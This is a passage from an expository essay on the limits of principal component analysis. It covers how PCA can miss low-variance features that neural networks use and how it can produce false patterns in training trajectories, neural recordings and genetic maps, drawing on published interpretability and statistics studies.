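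The researchers also ran PCA again on one new model of each kind. The second component explained 2.96% of the variance in the control model and 0.98% in the suppressed one. These percentages depend partly on the first component, whose share rose from 94.1% to 97.1%. In a fairer comparison that leaves out the first component, the second explains about 33% of the remaining variance in the suppressed model, compared with 50% to 53% in the original, the control and the two models with extra weight. This fall is smaller but still clear, although it rests on a single model per condition.

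The name "induction component" is a simplification. Wang and Murfet describe the component as the balance between the induction heads and the rest of the model, which respond to induction patterns in opposite ways. Suppressing the tokens also changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly selective. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

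### Finding the direction of a known concept

In all these studies, the researchers ran PCA first and interpreted the components afterwards. Other researchers start with a concept, such as politeness, and look for the direction in a model's activations that represents it. They might use the direction to detect the concept in a text, or to steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes.

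The simplest method, the difference in means, is to average the activations for polite requests and for rude requests separately, then subtract one average from the other. PCA can give a completely different answer. Suppose politeness affects only axis a, where polite requests average +1 and rude ones average −1, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. If the groups are the same size, the gap between them adds 1, so the total variance along a is 1.25. Suppose also that request length is unrelated to politeness and affects only axis b, where it produces a variance of 9.

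The covariance matrix is [[1.25, 0], [0, 9]]. The first principal component is b, which explains 88% of the variance but contains no information about politeness. The difference in means is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which points along a. PCA would put politeness first only if the group averages were beyond about ±3 along a.

The difference in means is only approximate in a small sample. With 72 requests in each group, the groups' average positions on b will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(9/72 + 9/72) = 0.5. A difference of that size would turn the estimated direction from (2, 0) to (2, 0.5), which is about 14 degrees away from a but still much closer to it than the direction PCA finds.

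PCA can also recover the direction a if the analyst applies it to differences between matched pairs. Suppose each polite request has a rude version of the same length. Subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of length and leaves a difference of about 2 or −2 along a, depending on the order of subtraction. PCA then returns a, provided the analyst varies the order. If she always subtracts rude from polite, every difference is close to +2, and centring the data removes the effect she is looking for. The pairs must be matched because, with pairs drawn at random, the variances double to 2.5 and 18, and the first component is b again.

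### PCA on the AxBench benchmark

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared these methods on two layers each of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, they assembled 144 training texts, half of which contained it, and about 72 other texts for testing, including difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

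The detection score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a text containing the concept is scored higher than one without it. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a response with a 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

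| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on pair differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Wu and colleagues applied PCA only to texts that contained the concept and used the first component as the concept's direction. Much of the variation among such texts probably comes from other properties, like the length of the requests in the example above. Including the texts without the concept made no significant difference. Linear artificial tomography, the version based on pair differences, used randomly drawn pairs, so its score is weak evidence of how well PCA would work on carefully matched pairs.

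PCA's detection score was still better than chance, which Wu and colleagues call impressive for a method that uses no labels. But both versions of PCA did substantially worse when only about 1% of the test texts contained the concept, as might happen in ordinary text.

The steering scores come from a form of intervention test, and they show that a method can detect a concept well without steering the model well. The linear probe, a classifier trained to recognise the concept, detected it almost as well as the difference in means but steered slightly worse than PCA. Prompting, which instructs the model in words to include the concept, steered far better than any direction in the table.

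Sparse autoencoders, a more recent alternative to PCA, learn a large set of directions that need not be perpendicular and represent each activation vector using only a few of them. They scored higher than PCA on both tasks. Wu and colleagues caution that these scores partly reflect the quality of the automatically generated feature labels. When the researchers used the training texts to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

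The main comparison doesn't include an equivalent version of PCA. In the politeness example, PCA's second component is the right direction, and an analyst with a few labelled requests could check the first two components and choose the second. The low scores are therefore evidence against using the first component as the direction of a concept, but they don't measure how well PCA would do if the analyst could choose among later components.

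## What can the leading components leave out?

In the politeness example, the first component contained nothing about politeness, and the analyst could find the right direction among the later components only because she already had a concept to look for. Someone exploring an unfamiliar network doesn't know what to look for. She usually plots the first two or three components, or keeps enough to explain a chosen share of the variance, and treats the rest as minor detail. Several experiments have examined what those later components can contain.

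### An easy feature and a hard one

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a network in which two features matter equally to the task. The network receives a list of ones and zeros and gives two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer is the value of one input, and the hard answer is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The remaining inputs are random, and the network has to learn to ignore them.

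If the four inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the sum is 3 and the answer for the hard feature is yes. Changing any one input changes the answer, so no single input gives any information about it. A weighted sum of the inputs can compute the easy feature but not this one. In the main runs, the researchers copied the easy input four times so that both features involved four inputs, and they report that this made little difference.

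The network had four hidden layers, the last with 64 units. It learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but by the end it got both answers right every time on inputs it had not seen in training. The output layer also computes both answers in the same way, each from a weighted sum of the same 64 activations.

The researchers then used linear regression to predict the 64 activations from the value of one feature, and calculated how much of the total variance this accounted for. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment, reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. In a plot of the first two components, the inputs form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible effect. An analyst with only this plot might conclude that the network does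 something very simple.

Next, the researchers kept only the leading components of one network's activations and measured its answers again. With two components, the easy answers were still perfect, but the hard ones were no better than chance until the researchers kept at least four. When they removed the leading components instead, the hard feature survived better than the easy one. As they trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature moved into later components.

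A feature with 5% of the variance can still determine an answer completely. Variance grows with the square of distance, so a feature with ten times the variance of another has only about √10, or 3.2, times the distance between its average activations for yes and no. The output layer can make up for the smaller distance by giving larger weights to the direction of the lower-variance feature, provided that little else varies along it.

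Lampinen and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the network uses both directions. They took the difference between the activations predicted for yes and for no, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed the network's answer on the chosen feature for every input without affecting the other answer, except when the change was extremely large. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller change than reversing the easy one, as expected from the distances.

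### Why the hard feature has so little variance

One cause is the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature first, and that feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was getting better at the hard feature. To test this explanation, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one. The gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

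The other cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways. A smaller version of the hard feature, true when exactly one of two inputs X and Y is 1, shows how this affects PCA. A network can compute it with one unit for "X or Y" and another for "X and Y", subtracting the second from the first.

| X | Y | Unit 1: X or Y | Unit 2: X and Y | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
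| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally common, each unit has a variance of 3/16 and their covariance is 1/16. The first component tracks the sum of the two units, which is the number of ones in the input, and explains two thirds of the variance. The second component tracks their difference, which is the answer, and explains only one third, even though the units serve only to compute the answer. If an analyst keeps only the first component, the reconstructed value of unit 1 minus unit 2 is 0.5 for every input, so the answer is lost.

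Another network might use one unit for "X but not Y" and another for "Y but not X", and add their outputs. The answer is again the second component, with a third of the variance, but the first is now X minus Y. No formula can convert either network's activations into the other's, because the "or" and "and" units give the same values for X alone as for Y alone, and the other pair gives the same values for two zeros as for two ones.

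To allow for such differences, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the regression using every possible pattern of the inputs behind the hard feature (16 patterns for four inputs). This counts all the variance that depends on those inputs alone, however the network encodes them. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features together, but disappeared when it had learned the hard feature first. In some of these cases, the hard inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy ones. Neither cause is therefore enough on its own to explain the gap.

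Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network answered perfectly on both. The researchers point out that a network is trained less on a rare feature and learns it later. Some of the difference also follows from the formula for two groups given earlier, p(1 − p)D². If the distance D between yes and no is the same for both features, one present in 10% of cases contributes only 36% as much variance as one present in half of them.

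Easy features do not always explain the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained ResNet image classifiers to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. The networks learned colour first and shape last, yet shape explained the most variance. When the image contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, colour and texture explained more than shape. In the original network, training with one widely used algorithm and dropout, which randomly switches off units, slightly favoured the hard feature by the end. An analyst therefore can't correct for this by assuming that PCA understates complex features by a fixed amount.

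### Familiar and unfamiliar brackets

All of these networks were small and worked on artificial data, and the researchers chose the features. An analyst usually has no list of features to check, so she might instead check whether the network gives the same outputs when she keeps only the leading components. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) found that a simplified model can pass this check on familiar inputs and fail it on new ones.

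The researchers trained small language models on sequences of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Each closing bracket had to match the most recent opening bracket that was still open. After "([]{", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}". They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening brackets they matched, so a model had to look back over everything in between.

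Each model had two layers, each with one attention head. An attention head computes two vectors for each position, a query and a key, and draws most heavily on the earlier positions whose keys best match the current position's query. The first head in these models appeared to compute how deeply nested each position was. The second head used that depth to find the matching bracket. Its queries and keys had 32 dimensions.

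Friedman and colleagues collected the second head's queries and keys for 1,000 training sequences and found their leading directions by singular value decomposition. They then projected every query and key onto the first few directions and ran the rest of the model as usual. With only four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on sequences whose structure had appeared in training. A sequence's structure is the order of its opening and closing brackets regardless of type, so "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure.

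On unfamiliar structures, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. A simplified version with eight directions also failed on some brackets nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. Anyone who had studied only the simplified model would have expected the original to do much worse on new sequences than it did.

The errors suggest that the discarded directions contained information about a position's exact depth. The leading directions blurred exact depth but still distinguished odd depths from even ones, which helps because two matching brackets always have an even number of brackets between them. On unfamiliar structures, the simplified head tended to attend too far back, to a bracket an even number of positions from the right one. On familiar structures, knowing whether the depth was odd or even was usually enough.

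Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the directions came only from training sequences, where a direction the model needs for greater depths might hardly vary. Adding deeper sequences to the sample could fix this. The second is that a feature may be present in the sample but vary too little to appear in the leading components, as in the easy and hard experiment. The failure on unfamiliar structures fits the second explanation better, because those sequences were no deeper than the training ones.

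Replacing the queries and keys with the nearest of a few cluster averages produced failures similar to those seen with PCA. Another simplification, which needed no sample of data, forced the second head to attend to only one position. This simplified model matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so a simplified model can also make the original look better than it is.

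### The same test on computer code

Code is a more realistic test because the next character depends on many overlapping clues. Friedman and colleagues trained larger models, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the model's prediction stayed the same, counting only characters the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, languages the models had never seen.

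Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no visible gap. The researchers think this is because human programmers leave other clues to the right bracket, so a model often doesn't need an exact count of the depth. The gap between languages was also small for spaces and reserved words, but it was larger for closing brackets and for names used earlier in the function, where the model has to find one particular place in the preceding text.

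The largest effect came from one head, which appeared to be an induction head, the kind that continues repeated phrases. Keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Most other heads mattered much less. But an interpretation normally involves several heads, and Friedman and colleagues note that simplifying them all together might produce larger errors.

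### Language outside the leading components

The bracket study kept a small number of directions. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested a strict threshold, 98% of the variance, on 21 language models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, English and Turkish.

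At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the language of the text from the model's activations. One version used the full activation vector, another used only the leading components that explained 98% of the variance, and a third used only the remaining components. Guessing would be right about one time in ten.

In the middle layers of many models, the leading components were about 9% accurate, no better than guessing. The discarded remainder was at least 99% accurate according to the paper's appendix, or 96% to 99% according to its main text. This gap appeared in every Qwen3 model, in SmolLM3, and in the BLOOM models with at least 1.1 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, it appeared in layers 1 to 28 out of 36.

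The other models did not follow this pattern. In the OPT and XGLM families, the leading components identified the language about as well as the full vector at every layer. The smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, was in between, and its accuracy never fell below 0.77. The difference lies in how many components made up the 98%. In the affected models, two components were enough at the layer where the effect was clearest, while the largest OPT model needed 3,477 of its 4,096.

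Comparing two dimensions with thousands is somewhat unfair, since a linear classifier would struggle to separate ten languages using two numbers. But if the two components had carried much linear information about language, accuracy should still have been above chance. As in the ResNet-18 study, the classifiers also show only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it, so this is weaker evidence about the model's computation than the easy and hard experiment.

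The result nevertheless undermines a PCA-based score that researchers had used to estimate how far a model's languages share a representation. To compute it, they keep the components that explain 98% of the variance, fit a cluster to each language, and count the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. If the discarded components contain the information about language, many tokens will fit the wrong cluster, and the score will be high regardless of the rest of the representation.

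The score was 0.79 for the largest BLOOM model but only 0.03 for both XGLM-4.5B, which is multilingual, and OPT-6.7B, which was trained almost entirely on English. PCA had hidden a difference between XGLM and OPT that appeared when the researchers trained the models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages. XGLM averaged 0.55, much closer to BLOOM's 0.60 than to OPT's 0.41. A score based on how often a token's nearest neighbours in the full space come from other languages also separated the two, with 0.44 for XGLM and 0.15 for OPT, compared with 0.40 for BLOOM.

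### How a few large activations dominate

Two components can account for nearly all the variance in a layer with thousands of units because variance depends on squared distances. Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated units, and 4,095 of them each have a variance of 1. The last unit is 5,000 for one token in a hundred and close to zero for the rest. By the same formula for two groups, its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 5,000², or 247,500. That is over 98% of the layer's total variance, so an analyst using the 98% threshold could stop after one component and discard the other 4,095 units.

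The large unit is not necessarily more important than the others. The first component mostly separates the rare tokens from the rest, and any information about language in the other units has almost no influence on the result. Centring the data would remove the problem only if the unit were large by the same amount for every token. Standardising would solve it in either case, but it has the drawback noted earlier.

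Holmström and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Timkey and van Schijndel, which found that the variance in language models' activations is often concentrated in a few dimensions. In their own results for Qwen3 models, two components, the minimum their method allowed, were enough to reach the chosen share of variance whether the layer had 1,024 units or 5,120. This concentration does not seem to harm the models, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages. It is a problem for measurement, though, so researchers should report how many components they needed to reach that share.

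### Why PCA is still useful

One reply to these results is that differences in variance reflect real differences in computation, because a network needs more steps to compute the hard feature than the easy one, and those steps show up in its activations. The differences also affect new classifiers trained on the network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained such classifiers to predict a label that depended equally on both features. When both features predicted the label well, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

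In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues sympathize with this view but reply that an analyst would still be wrong to take a feature's variance as a measure of how much the network's behaviour depends on it. This seems right, since the network in their experiment needed both features to do its task, even though one had ten times the variance of the other.

Ignoring variance would not solve the problem either. That network's two answers are weighted sums of 64 activations, so at most two directions in the layer can affect them directly. An analyst who studied all 64 dimensions equally would spend most of her time on noise. The easy feature that PCA found was also a real part of the computation. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that such biases limit what an analysis can establish but do not make its findings false.

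This makes PCA a reasonable way to propose hypotheses, which an analyst can then test by intervention. But the intervention tests only the hypothesis she proposed. If she changes the easy direction and the easy answer reverses, she has confirmed that the direction matters, but the result doesn't reveal the hard feature. A strong intervention can even hide another mechanism by overwhelming its effect on the output.

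Sparse autoencoders, a newer method, may have the same problem. They learn their directions by minimising the squared error of the reconstructed activations, so Lampinen and colleagues expect them to favour high-variance features too. Their 2025 paper recommends starting with behaviour instead, by listing what the system does and checking which parts of it the known features explain. In the network with two answers, this check would reveal the omission, because the leading components leave one answer at chance. For a large language model, the list has no obvious end, and the bracket results suggest that it should cover behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find the components.

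## When does a PCA plot show a pattern that the method produced?

A PCA plot can leave out something a network uses, and it can also show a clear pattern that corresponds to nothing in the network. The best-understood case is plots of training. A researcher saves a network's weights after every training step and plots each saved copy as a point on the first two principal components, to see the path the network took. In 2018, Hao Li and others noted that these two components contain most of the variance in such paths, so a network with millions of weights seemed to move almost within a plane. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the same plot looks like for a random walk, a path whose steps are chosen at random.

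### A random walk in many dimensions

A random walk starts at the origin and at each step adds a random vector that is independent of the earlier ones. In a space with many dimensions, two random steps are nearly perpendicular. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01. We can therefore simplify by assuming that every step has length 1 and is exactly perpendicular to all the others.

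The positions after three steps and after five steps then share the first three steps, and their dot product (the sum of the products of their coordinates) is 3. In general, the dot product of the positions after s and t steps is the smaller of s and t. The distances between the points are therefore the same in every such walk, so all the walks have the same shape even though their steps point in different directions.

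PCA needs only these dot products. The table of dot products between centred data points has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor, and its eigenvectors give the scores. For the walk, the eigenvectors are easiest to find from the inverse of the uncentred table. Away from the ends of the path, multiplying a list of numbers u by this inverse replaces each entry uₜ with 2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁.

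If the list is a wave, uₜ = cos(θt), the two neighbours of any entry add up to 2cos(θ)cos(θt), so the multiplication gives 2(1 − cos θ)cos(θt). This is the same wave times a constant, so waves are eigenvectors. The ends of the path need separate treatment, but they matter less as the walk gets longer. After centring, the waves that remain for a walk of n steps have θ = πk/n, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

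A matrix's inverse has the same eigenvectors but reciprocal eigenvalues, so the eigenvalue of component k is 1/[2(1 − cos(πk/n))]. When πk/n is small, this is close to n²/(π²k²). The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, so the eigenvalues sum to about n²/6. Dividing component k's eigenvalue by this total gives its share of the variance, about 6/(π²k²).

The first component therefore explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first two together explain 76%, even though the path took a new direction at every step. With 1,000 steps of length 1, the scores are as follows.

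| Step | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2 | 7.1 |
| 250 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | −7.1 |
| 750 | −10.1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −14.2 | 7.1 |

The first score follows half a cosine wave and the second a full one. Because cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Both are Lissajous curves, which come from plotting one such wave against another.

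Nothing changed at step 500, though an analyst might conclude from the table that training had two phases divided at that point. The plot bends because the first half of the walk is perpendicular to the second half, so the start, middle and end form a right-angled triangle and can't lie on a straight line. The same is true of any stretch of the walk, so if the analyst kept only the first 500 steps, the turning point would move to step 250.

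Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The observed and predicted scores generally differed by less than the width of the lines on their graph. The result does not require equal variance in every direction, but the steps must be able to spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. It also holds for long walks with momentum, a training technique that carries part of each step over into the next. If the walk drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the rest behave as before.

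### Comparison with real training runs

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. PCA on that many weights was not feasible, so they first projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions. The PCA plots of 1,500 consecutive steps from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk.

The parabola looks much the same whether or not a path leads anywhere useful, so it doesn't show whether training was aimless. The network did reach an accuracy of 71.46% on ImageNet images outside its training set. The plot was informative about training only where it departed from the random-walk pattern. The first component explained more variance than in a random walk, especially near the end of training, and the tips of the parabola turned slightly outward. The researchers take this as a sign that the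 network kept moving in a consistent direction over long stretches.

They also trained a linear model on CIFAR-10. By the middle of training, the variance was spread more evenly over the principal components, apart from the first. This resembles a random walk that is pulled towards a fixed point. Such a walk looks unconstrained at first but eventually wanders around the point at a nearly constant distance. When the pull was 0.01% of the distance per step, 1,000 simulated steps still gave the usual curves. With a pull of 10%, the curves were unrecognisable. The false pattern is therefore most likely when a process has not yet settled.

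Economists face a similar danger with time series in which each value stays close to the previous one. In *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) study how the eigenvalues of large covariance matrices behave for such series, and warn that the series can appear related when they are not.

### Phantom oscillations

Shinn (2023) used the name "phantom oscillations" for wave-shaped components in data that do not oscillate. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that phantom oscillations arise when signals are smooth, or when the same brief signal occurs slightly earlier or later in different recordings. Both conditions are common in neuroscience.

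A small example shows how shifts create a wave. Suppose a brain cell produces one burst of activity in each of three recordings, and the burst comes early, on time or late.

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early recording | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On-time recording | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Late recording | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First component (unscaled) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
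| Second component (unscaled) | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The first component explains 83% of the variance. Its loadings rise, fall below zero and return towards it, like one cycle of a wave, although no recording goes below zero or contains more than one burst. The component only describes the difference between early and late recordings. In a plot of the scores, the recordings form an arch with the on-time one at the top, much like the arch in the random walk's plot. Lining up the bursts before running PCA would remove both components, because the three recordings would then be identical.

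Smoothness has a similar effect. If the correlation between two positions depends only on how far apart they are, every position has the same relationship to its neighbours. The values at the neighbours of a point on a wave then again add up to a multiple of the wave's value at that point. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives this link for physical systems on a regular grid that behave alike at every location. The components correspond to waves, and the eigenvalues depend on how strongly each wave is present in the data.

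A blog post by Konstantin (2012) gives a recipe for trying this on a computer. It repeats each of 50 random numbers five times to make a sequence of 250 values, then makes 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. If the values pushed off one end reappear at the other, all positions are statistically alike, and the components should be close to waves even though the original sequence is random.

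In smooth data, slow waves explain more variance than fast ones, so PCA puts them in the earlier components. Kitouni and colleagues describe the resulting pattern as a series of components with different frequencies, ordered from low to high. Researchers had seen this in images long before Shinn's paper. Dyer and Kording cite work from 1992 in which PCA on photographs produced wave-like components.

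Many different datasets can have the same principal components. In one illustration, an oval cloud of points, a group of separate clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur all share the same components. More flexible methods can find structure that PCA misses, but they also produce false patterns. For example, one method designed to detect rotation in brain activity can find it where none exists.

### Gradients on genetic maps

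Elhaik (2022) recounts in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* that geneticists had argued about the same problem for decades. From the late 1970s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues ran PCA on the frequencies of gene variants in different places and drew each component as a map. They interpreted the gradients on these maps as traces of ancient migrations. Robert Sokal and colleagues objected that spatially random data can show apparent trends, and that nobody had compared the maps with what chance would produce.

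In 2008, Novembre and Stephens showed that PCA produces gradients from ordinary spatial data whenever similarity falls with distance. Genetic similarity would fall this way without any large migration if people mostly had children with others from nearby. A migration could also leave a gradient, so the gradient alone can't show which of the two happened.

The components may still contain information about location. In another 2008 paper, Novembre and others found that the first two components of European genetic data resembled a map of Europe. Elhaik disputes how well this works and calculates that the method placed only 24% of the samples in the correct country. Even a map that correctly showed where everyone's ancestors lived would not show how they got there.

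### Elhaik's colour model

Elhaik's main, broader argument is that PCA is unsuitable for population genetics. He tests it on twelve common uses, including tracing the origins of mixed populations, matching patients with controls in medical studies, placing ancient DNA among modern samples and inferring one person's ancestry. He also tests it on colours, because he knows how they are related, whereas the true history of human populations is often disputed.

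Each colour is represented by its amounts of red, green and blue, so red is (1, 0, 0) and black is (0, 0, 0). With equal samples of red, green, blue and black, the first two components explain 88% of the variance. The three primary colours form a triangle with black at its centre, 0.82 from each instead of the true distance of 1. The plot omits the direction that separates black from the others, (1, 1, 1), because that direction has the least variance. Geneticists often interpret a group that lies between others as a mixture of them, and by that rule black would be a mixture of red, green and blue.

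The plot also depends on the sample sizes. With 200 black samples and 10 of each primary colour, black is still at the centre. Cutting the blue samples from 10 to 5 halves the variance along the blue axis, so the direction PCA leaves out is now mainly that axis. A calculation from the covariance matrix shows that the distance between black and blue on the plot falls from 0.82 to about 0.07. Elhaik tells a satirical story about rival research groups who each "prove" that black descends from their favourite colour by changing the samples.

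He finds similar effects in human data. With 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 East Asians and 20 Oceanians, the East Asians look like a mixture of the other three groups. With 10 Europeans and 15 East Asians instead, the Europeans lie on a line between Africans and East Asians. He also clustered the points on plots that included 135 Chinese and 133 Japanese people. When the sample also included 5 Mexican-Americans, all the Chinese and Japanese clusters contained a single population, but with 50 Mexican-Americans, only 40% did.

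Explained variance did not help identify the right plot. Elhaik reproduced a well-known plot of Indian populations, in which the first two components explained less than 8% of the variance. In four of his five alternative plots, which suggested conflicting origins for the same people, they explained between 8% and 14%.

### What survives of the critique

Elhaik concludes that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation. The lower figure adds up the Google Scholar results for common PCA software, and the upper one is the number of results for "PCA" together with "genetics" or "genome". The searches don't show what a paper used PCA for, so they can't establish the claim by Elhaik's university, Lund, that all these articles based their conclusions on PCA results. The upper figure probably also includes papers about prostate cancer, which many authors abbreviate to PCa.

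*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, posted by the GitHub user dshriner, reworks the colour model in code. It separates two steps that Elhaik's plots combine: finding uncorrelated directions and discarding some of them. Finding the directions only rotates the data, so keeping all three components of the colour data preserves every distance exactly, whatever the sample sizes. The distortion comes entirely from dropping the third component.

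Elhaik accepts that the computation is correct but asks whether the results represent the original data properly. This remains a serious question for human genetics. When he reproduced a plot from a study of ancient Near Eastern genomes, the first two components explained only 1.35% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot of such data omits nearly all the differences between people.

His claim that PCA results are meaningless goes too far. PCA describes the variance in a particular sample, so its results should change when the sample changes. Two plots contradict each other only if someone takes the positions of the points as direct evidence of ancestry. PCA also did well in some of his tests. The colour groups remained recognisable when 90% of the values were missing. Their main features were still visible after he added 300 random variables, and disappeared only with 3,000.

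Only Elhaik's points about interpretation hold up. A group's position between two others is not evidence that it is a mixture of them, and distances on a plot can reflect how many people the researchers sampled. Gil McVean recommended equal sampling in 2009, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. In Elhaik's colour example, black is at the centre of the triangle even when the colour samples are equal. In 2008, Novembre and Stephens warned that PCA results depend on the details of the dataset but still considered the method very useful for summarising population structure, which is a more defensible position than Elhaik's.

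The freedom to choose samples also makes selective reporting easy. William Amos of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the study, is quoted in Technology Networks saying that researchers who run PCA several times will want to pick the result with the best story. The same article notes that Elhaik has spent years developing rival methods, two of which he recommends in his paper. That gives him a stake in the dispute, but he has published his data and code, so others can check his calculations.

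Analysts of neural networks have the same freedom, because they choose the inputs. Suppose an analyst plots a language model's activations for prompts about law, cooking and sport, and for some neutral prompts. If she removes half of the sport prompts, the sport cluster may land on top of the neutral one, even though the activations for the remaining prompts have not changed.

### Turning points that mean something

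Some researchers who study how networks develop during training warn against dismissing every curve of the expected shape as a product of the method. They argue that when training happens in stages, the first component tends to track how far development has progressed, and the turning point of the second tends to mark the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the middle of the training run. They have seen this in a few systems but have only a partial proof.

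Suppose a network stays near one state for 700 checkpoints (saved copies of its weights), near a second for 100 and near a third for 200, and the two jumps between states are equal in size and perpendicular. The first component explains 88% of the variance and puts the states in the order the network visited them. The second component turns at the middle state, between checkpoints 700 and 800, whereas for a random walk with equal steps it would turn at checkpoint 500.

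The analyst can test this by rerunning PCA without the first 300 checkpoints. The random walk's turning point would move to checkpoint 650, halfway through the remaining checkpoints. In the staged case, the turning point would stay at the middle state.

An early turning point is weaker evidence, because training steps often get smaller over time. A random walk with shrinking steps covers most of its distance early, so it also turns early. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model on artificial data, measured how quickly its steps shrank, and simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. The plots of the walk and the linear model looked very similar, and both resembled the plots of ResNet-50-v2 over its whole training run. Before treating a turning point as the boundary between two stages, an analyst should check that a random walk with the same step sizes doesn't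 turn at the same place.

### Comparing a plot with null data

This check is an example of a comparison with null data, which are simulated or shuffled data that lack the structure in question. The analyst runs PCA on many null datasets and counts how often they produce a pattern as strong as the real one. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of simulated brain cells, uses this method to test whether three input settings of its model varied together among the combinations that gave the desired result. It compares the variance each component explained in the original data with the variance explained in 10,000 shuffled datasets. Shuffling was a reasonable null because the combinations had no order in time.

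Shuffling is far too easy a test for a training run because it destroys the similarity between neighbouring steps. Even a random walk would look highly significant compared with shuffled data. Some standard rules for choosing the number of components have the same weakness, including two listed in an online course from SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan. Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those of random, uncorrelated data, and the broken-stick rule compares them with the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at random points.

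With 999 components, the longest piece of a randomly broken stick averages about 0.75% of the stick's length, whereas a random walk's first component explains 61% of the variance. The broken-stick rule would keep the walk's first 11 components, even though the data have no structure beyond that of a random walk. A useful null model has to preserve whatever could produce the pattern by itself: the number and size of the steps for a training run, the rate at which similarity falls with distance for spatial data, and the sample sizes for uneven groups.

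Kitouni and colleagues considered whether PCA had produced the spiral they saw in the embeddings of their network trained on atomic nuclei. They argued, among other things, that the network still predicted well when they kept only a few leading components. This shows that those components contain useful information, but not that their shape means anything. The first two components of a random walk would also preserve most of its path.

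They also argued that the plots had a richer structure than phantom oscillations would produce, including the separation of even and odd numbers. This argument compares shapes without a statistical test, but it is convincing for the even–odd split. Smoothness favours slow waves, in which neighbouring numbers have similar scores. An even–odd split is the fastest possible wave because it reverses at every step, so smoothness alone would put it among the last components instead of the first few.

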